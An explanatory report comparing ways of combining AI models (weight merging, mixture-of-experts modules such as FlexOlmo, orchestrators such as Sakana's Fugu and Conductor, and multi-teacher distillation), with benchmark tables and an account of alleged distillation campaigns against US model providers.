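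Research on image models supports this. In *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning*, Georgakilas, Panariello and colleagues (2026) adapted each specialist's text prompts before changing any weights. The weights then moved less, by 2.27 on average instead of 2.58 on the researchers' measure of distance, and the merged models consistently improved. The researchers also tried keeping one unchanged model and switching to the learned prompts for each task, without merging. This did about as well as leading merging methods, especially as the number of tasks rose from eight to 20, but someone had to specify the task.

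### Better specialists can make a worse merge

Sellers train a specialist to be good at its own job, but longer training can make it less suitable for merging. Horoi and colleagues tuned small language models on seven tasks, including answering questions and spotting paraphrases, for between two and 2,048 training steps, and merged the seven specialists from each stage. Between steps 256 and 2,048, the specialists' average accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.9%, while the accuracy of the merged models fell by at least 2.4 percentage points with every method except plain averaging, and by 4.5 points with TIES. Plain averaging held steady but was worse than the other methods overall.

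Their explanation is that in the later training steps, a specialist mostly memorizes a small number of difficult examples. This memorization depends on particular weight changes that conflict with those in other specialists. The merged model still handles the easy examples but has forgotten most of the hard ones.

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, repeated the experiment with newer models and got a partly different answer. They tuned specialists in five areas from Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights, and trained each specialist for five times as long as was best for it alone. By the end, merges by plain averaging had lost 14 to 23 percentage points. TIES merges did best when the specialists had trained well past their own best point, and gained 2.5 to 8.7 points from the extra training.

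According to Kozodoi and colleagues, overtrained specialists contain both more skill and more noise, and TIES removes much of the noise before averaging. They point to several differences from the earlier experiments, including larger models and a training method that lets the model change more. Neither study covers models close to the largest sizes. Wang and colleagues found that merging methods produce more similar results as models grow, so the choice of method may matter less at those sizes.

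Buyers rarely get to choose how long a specialist trained. They receive the version that performed best in the seller's tests, which may not be the version that merges best, and the seller has no reason to keep the others. Buyers can, however, try several merging methods on the same files, since each attempt takes little compute.

Kozodoi and colleagues measured how often merged models refused harmful requests when one of the five specialists available for merging was trained on safety data. With the 4-billion-weight model, merges by plain averaging never refused more than 25.5% of these requests, while one TIES merge refused 68.5%. Another method, which added specialists only if they improved accuracy on other tasks, never produced a refusal rate above 23%. The researchers suggest that it may have left out the safety specialist. Merging models only to raise their scores can therefore lose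 much of a safety specialist's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

### Parts made to fit

The specialists described so far were complete models, merged after training. Another approach is to plan for the combination before training begins, using a network design called a mixture of experts.

Each layer of an ordinary language model has an attention part, which relates the tokens in a text to one another, and a feedforward network, which then processes each token. A mixture of experts has several feedforward networks side by side in each layer. A small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token and blends their outputs. These "experts" are modules that don't work without the rest of the model.

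An early method of building such a model from separately trained parts was Branch-Train-MiX (BTX). It copies one base model several times and trains each copy on a different field. It then places the copies' feedforward networks side by side as modules and averages all their other parameters, including those for attention. The combined model is then trained on data from all the fields, so that a router learns which module to send each token to and the averaged parameters adjust to working with the modules. This last step takes a lot of compute and requires one party to have all the specialists' training data. BTX's predecessor, Branch-Train-Merge, left the copies whole and averaged their predictions.

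FlexOlmo does without the shared data. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, designed it for organizations such as hospitals and financial firms, which may have valuable text that they are not allowed to give to a model developer. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains and releases a public model. In the experiment, this had seven billion weights and had trained on one trillion tokens of web text.
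2. Each data owner downloads it and sets up two copies of its feedforward networks side by side. One copy stays frozen, as do the attention parts. The owner trains the other copy on private data, for 50 billion tokens in the experiment.
3. The owner also trains a router vector, a list of numbers that starts out as a summary of the owner's documents. Multiplying it by the model's representation of a token gives a score for how well the module suits that token.
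4. The developer collects the modules and stacks their router vectors to form the complete router. For each token, the modules with the highest scores do the work, and modules with higher scores count for more in the result.

Every module learns to work alongside the same frozen public module and the same attention parts, which makes it roughly compatible with the other owners' modules although it never trained with them. One weakness is that each router vector was trained only against the public one. Shi and colleagues correct for this with a small penalty on every private module's routing score, and they can also tune the router briefly on public text that resembles the private data.

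The full version has eight modules, one public and seven for particular kinds of text: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion weights but uses only 20 billion for each token, because only four modules are active at a time. The researchers simulated the seven data owners by assembling the datasets and training the modules themselves, so the experiment did not test how well the scheme copes with owners who make mistakes or train badly.

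The FlexOlmo paper compares joint training with a smaller version of FlexOlmo that has four modules, one each for public text, mathematics, code and educational text. The scores are averages over 24 tasks.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Mathematics specialist alone | 42.5 |
| Plain averaging of specialists' weights | 39.6 |
| BTX, with the final training on public data only | 40.0 |
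| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without the frozen copy in training | 38.8 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Joint training, same computing power, half the data | 46.3 |
| Joint training, all the data, twice the computing power | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo slightly outperformed a jointly trained mixture of experts that used the same computing power. Joint training needs about twice as much computation for each token of data, so this rival had seen only half the text. A joint model that saw all of it scored 51.5. Measured from the public model's 36.9, separate training achieved about three-quarters of the improvement that joint training achieved with the same data. That is a good result for modules that had never trained together, and much better than any merge of finished models in the same test. (BTX is at a disadvantage here, since its design calls for a last round of training on everyone's data.)

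Code was FlexOlmo's weak point. The model scored 17.3 on the coding tests, compared with 22.4 for the code specialist and 27.0 for the joint model trained on all the data.

There is some evidence that the combined model does more than route each question to the right module. The eight-module version of FlexOlmo scored 70.8 on a group of nine multiple-choice tests, compared with 68.7 for the public model and less for each of the seven specialists. No single module accounts for this small gain in general ability. But FlexOlmo also does more computation per token than any one specialist, and the researchers didn't separate the effect of the extra computation from the effect of combining the modules.

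The approach also worked on a stronger base. Shi and colleagues took a model that had trained on four trillion tokens and added modules for mathematics and code. It averaged 52.8, against 49.8 for OLMo 2 7B, a single model that continued from the same four-trillion-token checkpoint with an equal training budget. FlexOlmo needed 2.5 times as much computation to produce its answers, so some of its lead may come from that. (Which of these amounts of computing power a law should count is a separate question.)

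*Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) adapts the idea to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The FlexOlmo recipe did not carry over directly, because keeping all the shared parts frozen made the specialists significantly worse at this stage. The paper's method, BAR, therefore lets some of those parts change while the specialists are trained. It then joins the finished modules to the original one and trains only the router. The router needs examples from every field, but 5% of the fine-tuning data is enough, so this last step takes little compute. However, BAR loses the strict separation that FlexOlmo offered, since somebody has to hold a sample of everyone's data.

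### Parts bought as found

FlexOlmo depends on steps that module owners take before sharing their modules. They agree on one public checkpoint, leave the same parts frozen and supply a router vector with each module. Companies that sell finished models have no reason to take these steps unless they already expect their products to be combined.

The same architecture is of little use without that preparation. When Shi and colleagues left out the frozen copy and let the specialists train freely, the assembled model scored 38.8, barely better than the public model and worse than the mathematics specialist alone. Combining specialists from unrelated sellers would work this well at best, and only if they happened to share a base model.

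A buyer with computing power could repair the combined model by training it further, as BTX does, but this takes data from every field the specialists cover. A buyer who has this data and can afford the training could also tune a single model directly, although starting from finished specialists might save part of the cost. Both options go beyond assembling purchased parts. The licence on each part may also restrict merging.

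The situation would change if many data owners started publishing modules for one popular base model. They might do this for ordinary reasons, such as earning money from text they can't release. A buyer could then collect modules from sellers who had never dealt with one another and expect them to work together. Each seller would know that its module was meant to be combined with others, but not which ones.

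Even then, the buyer would have to ask whether the result was better than a model anyone can download. The full version of FlexOlmo averaged 48.5 on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. Qwen2.5 7B, an ordinary open-weight model with about a fifth as many weights, scored 90% on GSM8K and 74% on MATH in tests by Hauzenberger and colleagues. The two teams tested under different conditions, and FlexOlmo hadn't been tuned to follow instructions, but these differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Public data on mathematics is plentiful, so single models are already good at it. Modules have better prospects in fields where the useful data is private, because a developer of a single model can't train on text that its owners won't share.

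## How far does an orchestrator over several models get?

Orchestration, unlike merging, doesn't require the models' weights or a common base model, so it can combine closed models from rival companies. In June 2026, the Tokyo company Sakana AI began selling an orchestrator called Fugu, which customers use through one API as if it were a single model.

Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of an orchestrator. Fugu picks one worker model for each input, while Fugu-Ultra can have several workers collaborate. The available workers include Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

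### Picking a worker

Fugu's orchestrator is a language model that helps choose a worker without having to write anything, so it adds little delay. As it reads a request, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, which represent what it has read so far. Fugu passes one hidden state to a small added component, the selection head, which scores each worker. The system then sends the request to the selected worker.

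In a task with many turns, Fugu chooses a model at each turn. On Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, it alternated between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and used Opus for critical debugging.

Sakana AI trained Fugu in two stages. It first ran every worker several times on questions with known answers and averaged each worker's results. It then converted the averages into targets:

target for a worker = exp(its average / τ) ÷ the sum of exp(average / τ) over all workers

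The constant τ controls how strongly the targets favour the best worker. If three workers average 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and τ is 0.3, their targets are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The orchestrator learned to choose workers in proportion to their targets. Two equally good workers get equal targets, so the training doesn't force an arbitrary choice between them.

The second stage used whole tasks, such as coding jobs with file edits, tool calls and error messages. Sakana AI made many slightly altered copies of the orchestrator, ran them on the tasks, and combined the changes from the most successful copies into the next version. The only feedback this method, called sep-CMA-ES, needs is whether each task succeeded. Training changed only the selection head and some scaling factors inside the language model.

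Fugu is based on an earlier system, Trinity, described in *TRINITY* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They built Trinity around a coordinator with 0.6 billion parameters and trained fewer than 20,000 parameters in it. Trinity also gives the selected model a role. A thinker plans, a worker carries out a step, and a verifier accepts the answer or asks for a revision, with at most five turns in all. Fugu has no roles, which saves time.

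Such a small coordinator probably couldn't divide up a hard problem, but the thinker does that instead. Xu and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell from the hidden states, without any errors, which of four benchmarks a question came from. Choosing a worker may therefore require little more than recognising the type of question, although real requests are less tidy than benchmark questions. The harder part of the joining happens inside the workers, which are general models.

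### Writing a workflow

For each request, Fugu-Ultra's orchestrator writes a workflow of up to five steps. Each step specifies a subtask in ordinary language, the worker that should do it, and the earlier answers that worker can access. The user receives the answer from the last step.

The method comes from Conductor, which Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues built at the same company and described in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025). In one example, the user wants a program that counts certain sections of a list. Conductor has model 2 devise an efficient algorithm, with an empty access list, and then has model 0 write it in Python, with access to everything so far. A workflow can also have two models attempt a problem separately and a third compare their answers.

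Conductor learns by trial and error. A workflow earns 0 if the system can't read it, 0.5 if it is readable but leads to a wrong answer, and 1 if the answer is right. For each question, Conductor writes a group of workflows, and the training method, GRPO, compares each with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Four workflows with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 get advantages of about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the first workflow more likely and the last one less likely.

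Training an orchestrator is cheap compared with training a frontier model. Nielsen and colleagues started from an open-weight model with seven billion weights and trained it on 960 problems, using two H100 chips. Training ran about 51,000 workflows. The finished system costs about 2.4 cents per question, and at that price the workers' answers during training would have cost roughly $1,200.

Fugu-Ultra extends the method to workers that use tools. Within a workflow, a worker can read what the others did only if its access list allows it. Sakana AI says that without this separation, the other workers tend to follow the first one's approach and so contribute little. Workers can read the tool use from earlier workflows in the same conversation, so they don't have to repeat it.

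The separation can make checking more useful. In one task, GPT-5.5 built a server for distributing software packages and reported that it was reachable. Opus 4.8 then looked for risks and found that GPT-5.5's check had reached a leftover server process and that several commands would fail. GPT-5.5 used these findings to finish the job.

### Fugu-Ultra against its own workers

Sakana AI tested Fugu-Ultra on eleven benchmarks. The table compares it with whichever of the three named workers did best on each.

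| Benchmark | Fugu-Ultra | Best named worker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE Bench Pro, software engineering | 73.7 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) | +4.5 |
| Terminal Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 82.1 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) | +3.9 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming problems | 93.2 | 88.5 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | +4.7 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, harder programming problems | 90.8 | 88.4 (GPT-5.5) | +2.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions | 50.0 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) | +0.2 |
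| CharXiv Reasoning, scientific charts | 86.6 | 84.2 (Opus 4.8) | +2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | +1.2 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 58.7 | 58.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | −0.2 |
| τ³ Banking, customer service | 20.6 | 20.6 (Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5) | 0 |
| Long Context Reasoning, long documents | 73.3 | 74.3 (GPT-5.5) | −1.0 |
| MRCRv2, finding details in long texts | 93.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) | −1.2 |

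Fugu-Ultra won seven, tied one and lost three, with an average lead of about 1.5 points. Its clearest gains were in coding.

None of Fugu-Ultra's three workers is the best at everything. GPT-5.5 has the highest average, at 70.5. Using the best worker for each benchmark would give 72.8, which is a harder baseline to beat, and Fugu-Ultra averages 74.4. A user could therefore get more than half of Fugu-Ultra's lead over GPT-5.5 by looking up which model is best at each kind of task and using that one.

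The simpler Fugu averages 71.9, which is lower than someone would get by looking up the best worker. It fell furthest short on SWE Bench Pro, where it scored 59.0 although Opus 4.8, one of its workers, is listed at 69.2. Either Fugu often chose the wrong worker or the two scores come from different test conditions.

Fugu and its workers may have been tested under different conditions. Sakana AI measured all of Fugu's scores itself but took most of the workers' scores from their developers or from public leaderboards. On LiveCodeBench, it fixed a fault in its testing software that had made some valid programs fail, then compared Fugu's score with scores published by another company, Vals AI. Part of Fugu's 4.7-point lead may come from the fix. The comparison on LiveCodeBench Pro is fairer because Sakana AI ran the workers itself, and Fugu led by 2.4 points.

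### What the mixture adds

To allow for Trinity's extra computation, Xu and colleagues gave each single model five times the usual output limit, matching Trinity's maximum of five turns. Trinity still did better on average. On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, it scored 88.0% against the runner-up's 86.4%, or 11.76% fewer errors. On AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, it solved one more than the best single models under the standard limit.

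A higher output limit only helps a model that uses it, and these experiments also set the models' reasoning effort to the minimum. In Nielsen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 solved 46.7% of the AIME problems under the standard limit and 90.8% with full reasoning and no tight limit. On AIME, GPQA Diamond and the coding test BigCodeBench taken together, Conductor led the best single model by 9.6 points under tight limits and 4.3 points without them. Much of its advantage in the restricted tests therefore seems to come from making up for reasoning that the workers weren't allowed to do.

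On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Conductor scored 93.1% at 0.9 cents per question, while asking GPT-5 five times and taking the most common answer scored 91.3% at 1.4 cents. Conductor saves money on easy questions by planning only one or two steps.

Nielsen and colleagues also separated the effect of planning from the effect of using different models, by giving every step of Conductor's workflows to GPT-5. These are averages over AIME, BigCodeBench and GPQA Diamond without tight limits:

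| System | Average |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 68.6 |
| Conductor with GPT-5 as every worker | 69.8 |
| Best single model for each benchmark | 71.0 |
| Conductor with the mixed pool | 72.9 |

Planning added 1.2 points, and using a mixture of models added another 3.1. Most of that second gain came from the two benchmarks where GPT-5 was weaker than the other models. On AIME, where GPT-5 was far ahead, the version with only GPT-5 did as well as the full mixture.

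*AdaptOrch* (Yu, 2026) cites a test in which Self-MoA, which queries one top model several times instead of combining different models, beat a mixture of models by 6.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended answers. The models' relative strengths may explain this result, which seems to contradict the case for mixtures. If one model is the best at everything in a test, sending a question to another model gives up a better answer. Mixtures should do better when the models have different strengths and the orchestrator knows what they are.

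### When more models make things worse

An orchestrator that hasn't learned its workers' strengths can do worse than one of them alone. Nielsen and colleagues replaced their trained Conductor with GPT-5, gave it the same instructions, and had it plan workflows for two pools of workers. One pool contained only GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other added four weaker options based on open-weight models.

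| System | LiveCodeBench | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 82.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 directing three frontier models | 67.4 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5 directing all seven | 50.9 | 60.0 |
| Trained Conductor directing all seven | 83.9 | 75.6 |

GPT-5 did better on its own than when managing a team of models, and adding weaker models to the team lowered its score by another ten points. GPT-5 relied on the weaker models too much. For example, it had an open-weight model check the final answer, and that model often broke the required format. GPT-5 also didn't account for Claude being relatively weak at LiveCodeBench problems.

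A fixed arrangement called Mixture-of-Agents had similar trouble. It asks every model for an answer and has one of them combine the results. Under tight limits it scored 38.6 on LiveCodeBench, against 57.5 for GPT-5 alone, because wrong answers from weaker models misled the one doing the combining. It also used about six times as many tokens per question as Conductor. (The test chose the combining model at random, so a better choice would probably have helped.)

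Besides a collection of models and a capable model to manage them, a buyer needs training problems with known answers. Conductor learned the strengths of its worker models from thousands of attempts at such problems. These are easy to find in mathematics and coding, but not in fields such as law, where software can't check the answers.

Training mostly taught these orchestrators to avoid the weaker models. On LiveCodeBench, Trinity ended up using only the three closed models in its pool of seven. Conductor normally used open-weight models only in specific situations, though they were sometimes better than GPT-5 at formatting the final answer correctly.

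### Longer tasks and early users

Benchmarks of short questions may miss the benefits of orchestration on longer work. Sakana AI tested this with AutoResearch, where an AI agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model, runs it, and keeps the changes that help. The score measures how well the small model predicts text, and lower is better. Each system had three runs of 123 experiments.

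Fugu-Ultra averaged 0.9774 and the best rival averaged 0.9781, where lower is better. Its lead of 0.0007 is much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.0019 between Fugu-Ultra's runs, so three runs are too few to tell which system is better. The best runs of two rivals, at 0.9758 and 0.9766, also beat Fugu-Ultra's average. Fugu-Ultra's results varied more than those of two of the three rivals, although Sakana AI claims that Fugu-Ultra was also more consistent.

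Fugu-Ultra's lead was larger in a test with classical Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered across the page. Each system wrote programs to recover the reading order and improved them over many rounds. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Fugu-Ultra scored 0.776, the best rival 0.642 and the simpler Fugu 0.473. This result is a better sign of what orchestration can do on unusual tasks, but the test used only 25 pages, and the systems seem to have improved their programs on the same pages used for the final scores.

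Outside users had mixed experiences in the first days, according to The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026). The AI researcher Ethan Mollick called Fugu-Ultra "incredibly slow". His usual coding tests took 30 minutes, and he thought the results were fine but not as good as those from Anthropic's Fable 5. Another user used up a five-hour quota on one prompt and got a game that needed seven or eight rounds of fixes before it ran.

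Not everyone found Fugu slow or expensive. One user had Fugu-Ultra and Opus 4.8 build the same simple game. Fugu-Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but he preferred Opus's game. Several developers praised Fugu for code review, rating it about equal to Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 at that task.

Sakana AI's own testers were more enthusiastic. One said that Fugu found more than twenty issues in a code review where other tools flagged about three. The extra issues could have been real bugs or false alarms. All of these reports, including the critical ones, are anecdotes, and most come from coding.

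### "Without the risk of export controls"

Sakana AI's launch announcement, *Sakana Fugu*, promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls" soon after the US directive that restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company argues that depending on a single supplier is dangerous for a business or a country, and that Fugu can replace any worker model whose provider withdraws it. Fugu's pool didn't include Fable 5 or Mythos Preview, yet the company says Fugu-Ultra performs about as well as both.

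Having several suppliers protects a customer from losing one of them. But as The Decoder points out, Fugu depends on the models in its pool, and it has fewer options if several providers restrict access at once. All three named workers come from American companies, so one government could restrict them all with a single measure.

Losing even one provider could cancel out the orchestrator's gains. If Opus 4.8 were withdrawn, the best named worker on SWE Bench Pro would be GPT-5.5, which scores 58.6 compared with Opus's 69.2. That 10.6-point drop is more than twice what Fugu-Ultra added to Opus's score. Over all eleven benchmarks, the best available worker's average would fall by about 1.5 points, as much as Fugu-Ultra's average lead. Fugu-Ultra might recover some of this loss by using the other workers differently, which Sakana AI could test by removing one provider at a time and rerunning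 the benchmarks.

Sakana AI plans to add open-weight models and its own models to the pool. These would be safer from foreign restrictions, but Fugu would then have to get frontier performance from weaker parts. The benchmark results give little evidence about whether it could, because Fugu's three named workers are all frontier general models. For the same reason, Fugu is not evidence that narrow models are enough.

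### Teams of weaker models

Nielsen and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on orchestrating weaker models. They trained Conductor further on random subsets of its model pool, then restricted it to open-weight models. Using only those models, Conductor beat Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10%. This suggests that orchestration can help more when the component models have more room to improve.

However, the test kept the tight limits on reasoning and length. Sonnet 4 solved 35.3% of AIME problems under those limits and 74.3% without them. The open-weight models were under the same limits, but Conductor could combine several of their answers. The result shows that a team of open-weight models can beat a closed model when every answer has to be short, but not that the team would still win if Sonnet 4 could reason at length.

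Yu used five cheaper models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and varied how they worked together. Yu's system, AdaptOrch, maps which subtasks depend on which others. It runs independent subtasks in parallel and dependent ones in sequence, appoints a lead agent when many subtasks are closely linked, and otherwise mixes these approaches. Yu reports improvements of 12% to 23% over using one fixed arrangement for everything. This result is useful to someone who already has several models, but it doesn't show how they compare with a stronger single model.

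Yu also argues that the arrangement matters more than the choice of models once the models are about equally good. The argument rests on a lower bound:

variation due to arrangement ÷ variation due to model choice ≥ (ω − 1)² (1 − γ)² ÷ (4ε²k)

Here k is the number of subtasks, ω is how many can run at once, γ is how closely they depend on one another, and ε is the largest gap between the models' scores. With k = 6, ω = 3, γ = 0.4 and ε = 0.05, the ratio of variation due to arrangement to variation due to models is at least 24. But the proof outline measures the first by running time and the second by benchmark scores. The ratio therefore compares differences in speed with differences in accuracy, and doesn't show that a better arrangement produces better answers.

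Smaller models also let researchers study which members of a team matter. In *Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration*, Ghosh, Nath and colleagues (2026) made ten "experts" from three models of about eight billion weights each by varying the randomness in their answers. An orchestrator read the first 30 tokens from each expert and decided which to use and in what order. On a coding benchmark, it put one of the same two experts first in about two-thirds of the sequences.

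Ghosh and colleagues found that some experts the orchestrator chose often had little influence on it, while some it rarely chose had a lot. They measured influence by how much a small change in an expert's output would alter the orchestrator's choices. The number of requests each seller's model receives is therefore a poor guide to which model the system can't do without. However, an expert could influence the orchestrator's choices without making the final answer more accurate.

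The experiment also depended on a stronger, much larger language model during training. The orchestrator learned partly by matching the team's answers to that model's, though the finished system ran without it. Some of the knowledge of how to combine the small models may therefore have come from the large one.

Even the smallest models in these experiments were general language models that could follow written instructions on many subjects; none was built to be narrow. Nielsen and colleagues describe adding other kinds of workers, such as protein-structure predictors and robot-control models, as an unexplored extension. An orchestrator could send a molecule to a protein-structure predictor and use the result. But in Trinity's terms, the predictor could only be a worker, because it can't plan a task or verify another model's answer. A team made up entirely of such models would have no planner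 or verifier.

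## Can a general model be trained on the outputs of several others?

An orchestrator needs its worker models to stay available. Distillation needs its teachers only while the student model is learning from their outputs.

### What the student learns

The simplest version uses only text. A developer sends questions to a teacher, saves the answers and trains the student to predict them one token at a time. For each token, training tries to reduce

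loss = −log(student's probability for the token the teacher produced)

Suppose a program could continue with either of two tokens, and the teacher assigns them probabilities of 90% and 10%. The teacher produces the first token, to which the student assigned 50%. The student's loss is 0.69, and training raises its probability for that token. The saved text doesn't include the 10% that the teacher assigned to the other token.

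"Distillation" originally meant matching the teacher's whole list of probabilities, which carries more information per token than text alone. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in AI researcher Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, points out that this isn't possible with models behind an API, because customers don't get the full list. They have to train on the text instead.

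Text-only training has another weakness, which the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes as exposure bias. The student trains on the teacher's answers, so it gets no training in recovering from its own mistakes. If it makes an error in the third step of a long task, it may face a situation unlike anything in the training text, and further errors follow.

On-policy distillation avoids this by having the student answer the question. The teacher then calculates its own probabilities at each point in the student's answer, and training reduces

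loss at one point = sum over tokens of p × log(p ÷ q)

where p is the student's probability for a token and q is the teacher's. In the example, a student at 50% and 50% has a loss of 0.51. At 80% and 20%, the loss is only 0.04. This method normally requires the teacher's weights, since somebody has to run the teacher on the student's text and read off the probabilities.

### Several teachers for one student

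With several teachers, each question can go to the one best at that kind of task. Developers already use this method to combine their own specialist models. Solar Open 2 has twelve teachers with 250 billion weights each. Because each question goes to only one teacher, the teachers' total computation doesn't grow with their number, but storage does. The twelve don't fit on the chips together, so the developer keeps copies in ordinary memory and swaps in the teacher for the next question.

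The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a student model with five teacher models, one each for software engineering, general agentic reasoning, terminal use, web coding and general knowledge. The developers chose on-policy distillation because merging models or fine-tuning on one field after another often causes a "see-saw effect", in which improving one skill damages another.

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Consolidate*, compared the main ways of combining specialists. They started from a further pre-trained version of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and made six specialists from it, one each for instruction following, perception, business tasks with tools, business understanding, general reasoning and domain-specific reasoning. They then tried to put all six skills into the starting model, giving each method the same pool of questions and the same training budget.

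| Model | Average score | Share of the specialists' gain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.10 | 0% |
| Trained on specialists' correct answers, text only | 70.48 | 10.7% |
| Trained on specialists' answers and probabilities | 70.96 | 24.2% |
| Basic on-policy distillation | 71.17 | 30.0% |
| TIES merging | 71.61 | 42.3% |
| Best earlier on-policy method | 72.95 | 79.8% |
| Liang and colleagues' full method | 73.57 | 97.0% |
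| The six specialists, each in its own field | 73.67 | 100% |

The text-only method, the only one available to a customer with hosted access, performed worst. It lowered the scores for business tasks with tools from 72.90 to 70.70 and for general reasoning from 75.26 to 74.12.

The full method first averages the weights of the starting model and all six specialists, which makes the student's likely next tokens more similar to the teachers'. Training then concentrates on questions that a specialist answers correctly and the starting model doesn't. Each teacher counts equally, however long its answers are. A frozen copy of the averaged model serves as a seventh teacher to preserve the student's existing abilities. A short final round trains any skill that still lags. The main round used only about 42,000 new questions, plus repeats of those the student got wrong.

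The final student beat the perception specialist by 62.90 to 61.63, so a student can do at least slightly better than its teacher at the teacher's own job. However, four of the six scores come entirely from the company's private tests. All six cover fields that had a specialist, so they don't show whether the student also got better at tasks that none of the teachers trained for.

Other results are less one-sided. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which well-tuned training on saved answers matched the on-policy method, and merging recovered most of the gains. Liang and colleagues attribute such results to specialists that had changed little from their shared starting point. Their own specialists had trained for much longer and moved further from it.

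Adding teachers does not always help. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) reports that, at three model sizes, a student with several teachers did no better than one taught by the best single specialist. Feedback on following instructions varied several times as much as feedback on mathematics and dominated the student's training, so the student gained little of the mathematics specialist's advantage. Most of the improvement from correcting this imbalance came from scaling down the instruction-following feedback.

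All of Liang and colleagues' specialists share a starting model, a network design and a tokenizer. A buyer with teachers from rival companies would have none of these advantages. If the teachers are closed models, the buyer also can't average their weights or read their probabilities, which rules out most of what raised the result from 10.7% to 97%. But the specialists started only 3.57 points ahead of the student. A weak student has more to learn from a much stronger teacher, and may learn a larger share of it from text.

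### Sixteen million exchanges

The largest reported cases of distillation from other companies' models are allegations. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using its Claude models to improve their own. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on access from China. It attributed the traffic to the three developers with "high confidence", based on technical records and, in some cases, corroboration from other companies.

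| Developer | Exchanges | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use, orchestration |

MiniMax accounts for nearly four-fifths of the total. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and reports that MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

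Anthropic didn't give the length of the exchanges. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would contain 32 billion tokens. That is a lot for post-training. Olmo 3, an open model, had a fine-tuning set of 20 billion tokens, according to Interconnects. But it is little compared with pre-training. It is 0.8% of the four trillion tokens used to train the stronger of the two base models in the FlexOlmo experiments, and that model is small by current standards.

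The assumed number of tokens per exchange may be too low, since coding agents send and receive whole files and long records of their work. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. That would be 4% to 10% of four trillion, no longer a tiny share, although the developers would presumably have filtered out much of it before training.

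DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges amount to little training data whether they average 2,000 tokens each (0.3 billion in total) or 25,000 (less than four billion). Lambert expects them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and suspects that a small team was running an experiment.

Anthropic later made a larger allegation in a letter to a Senate committee, accusing Alibaba of conducting nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts, according to an article by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, that would be another 58 billion tokens.

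OpenAI had also complained in a February 2026 letter to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, as Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times (2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI describing Chinese developers as moving from collecting chains of reasoning to combining several techniques, including data cleaning and training on preferences between answers. The article also covers Google's complaint about a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that aimed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English.

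### Six companies and many teachers

In September 2026, US intelligence, cyberdefence and law enforcement agencies made a broader accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through unauthorised resellers, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

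The agencies claim that the companies tried to distil the best capabilities of each American model. If so, they were trying to give one student the strengths of several teachers, which is the aim of this route. The agencies' list for DeepSeek includes versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok as teachers, and skills ranging from legal work to creative writing. StepFun allegedly used four Claude models and five GPT models to improve Step 4's coding and agentic work. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list teachers and skills separately, so readers can't check whether each teacher supplied the skill it was best at.

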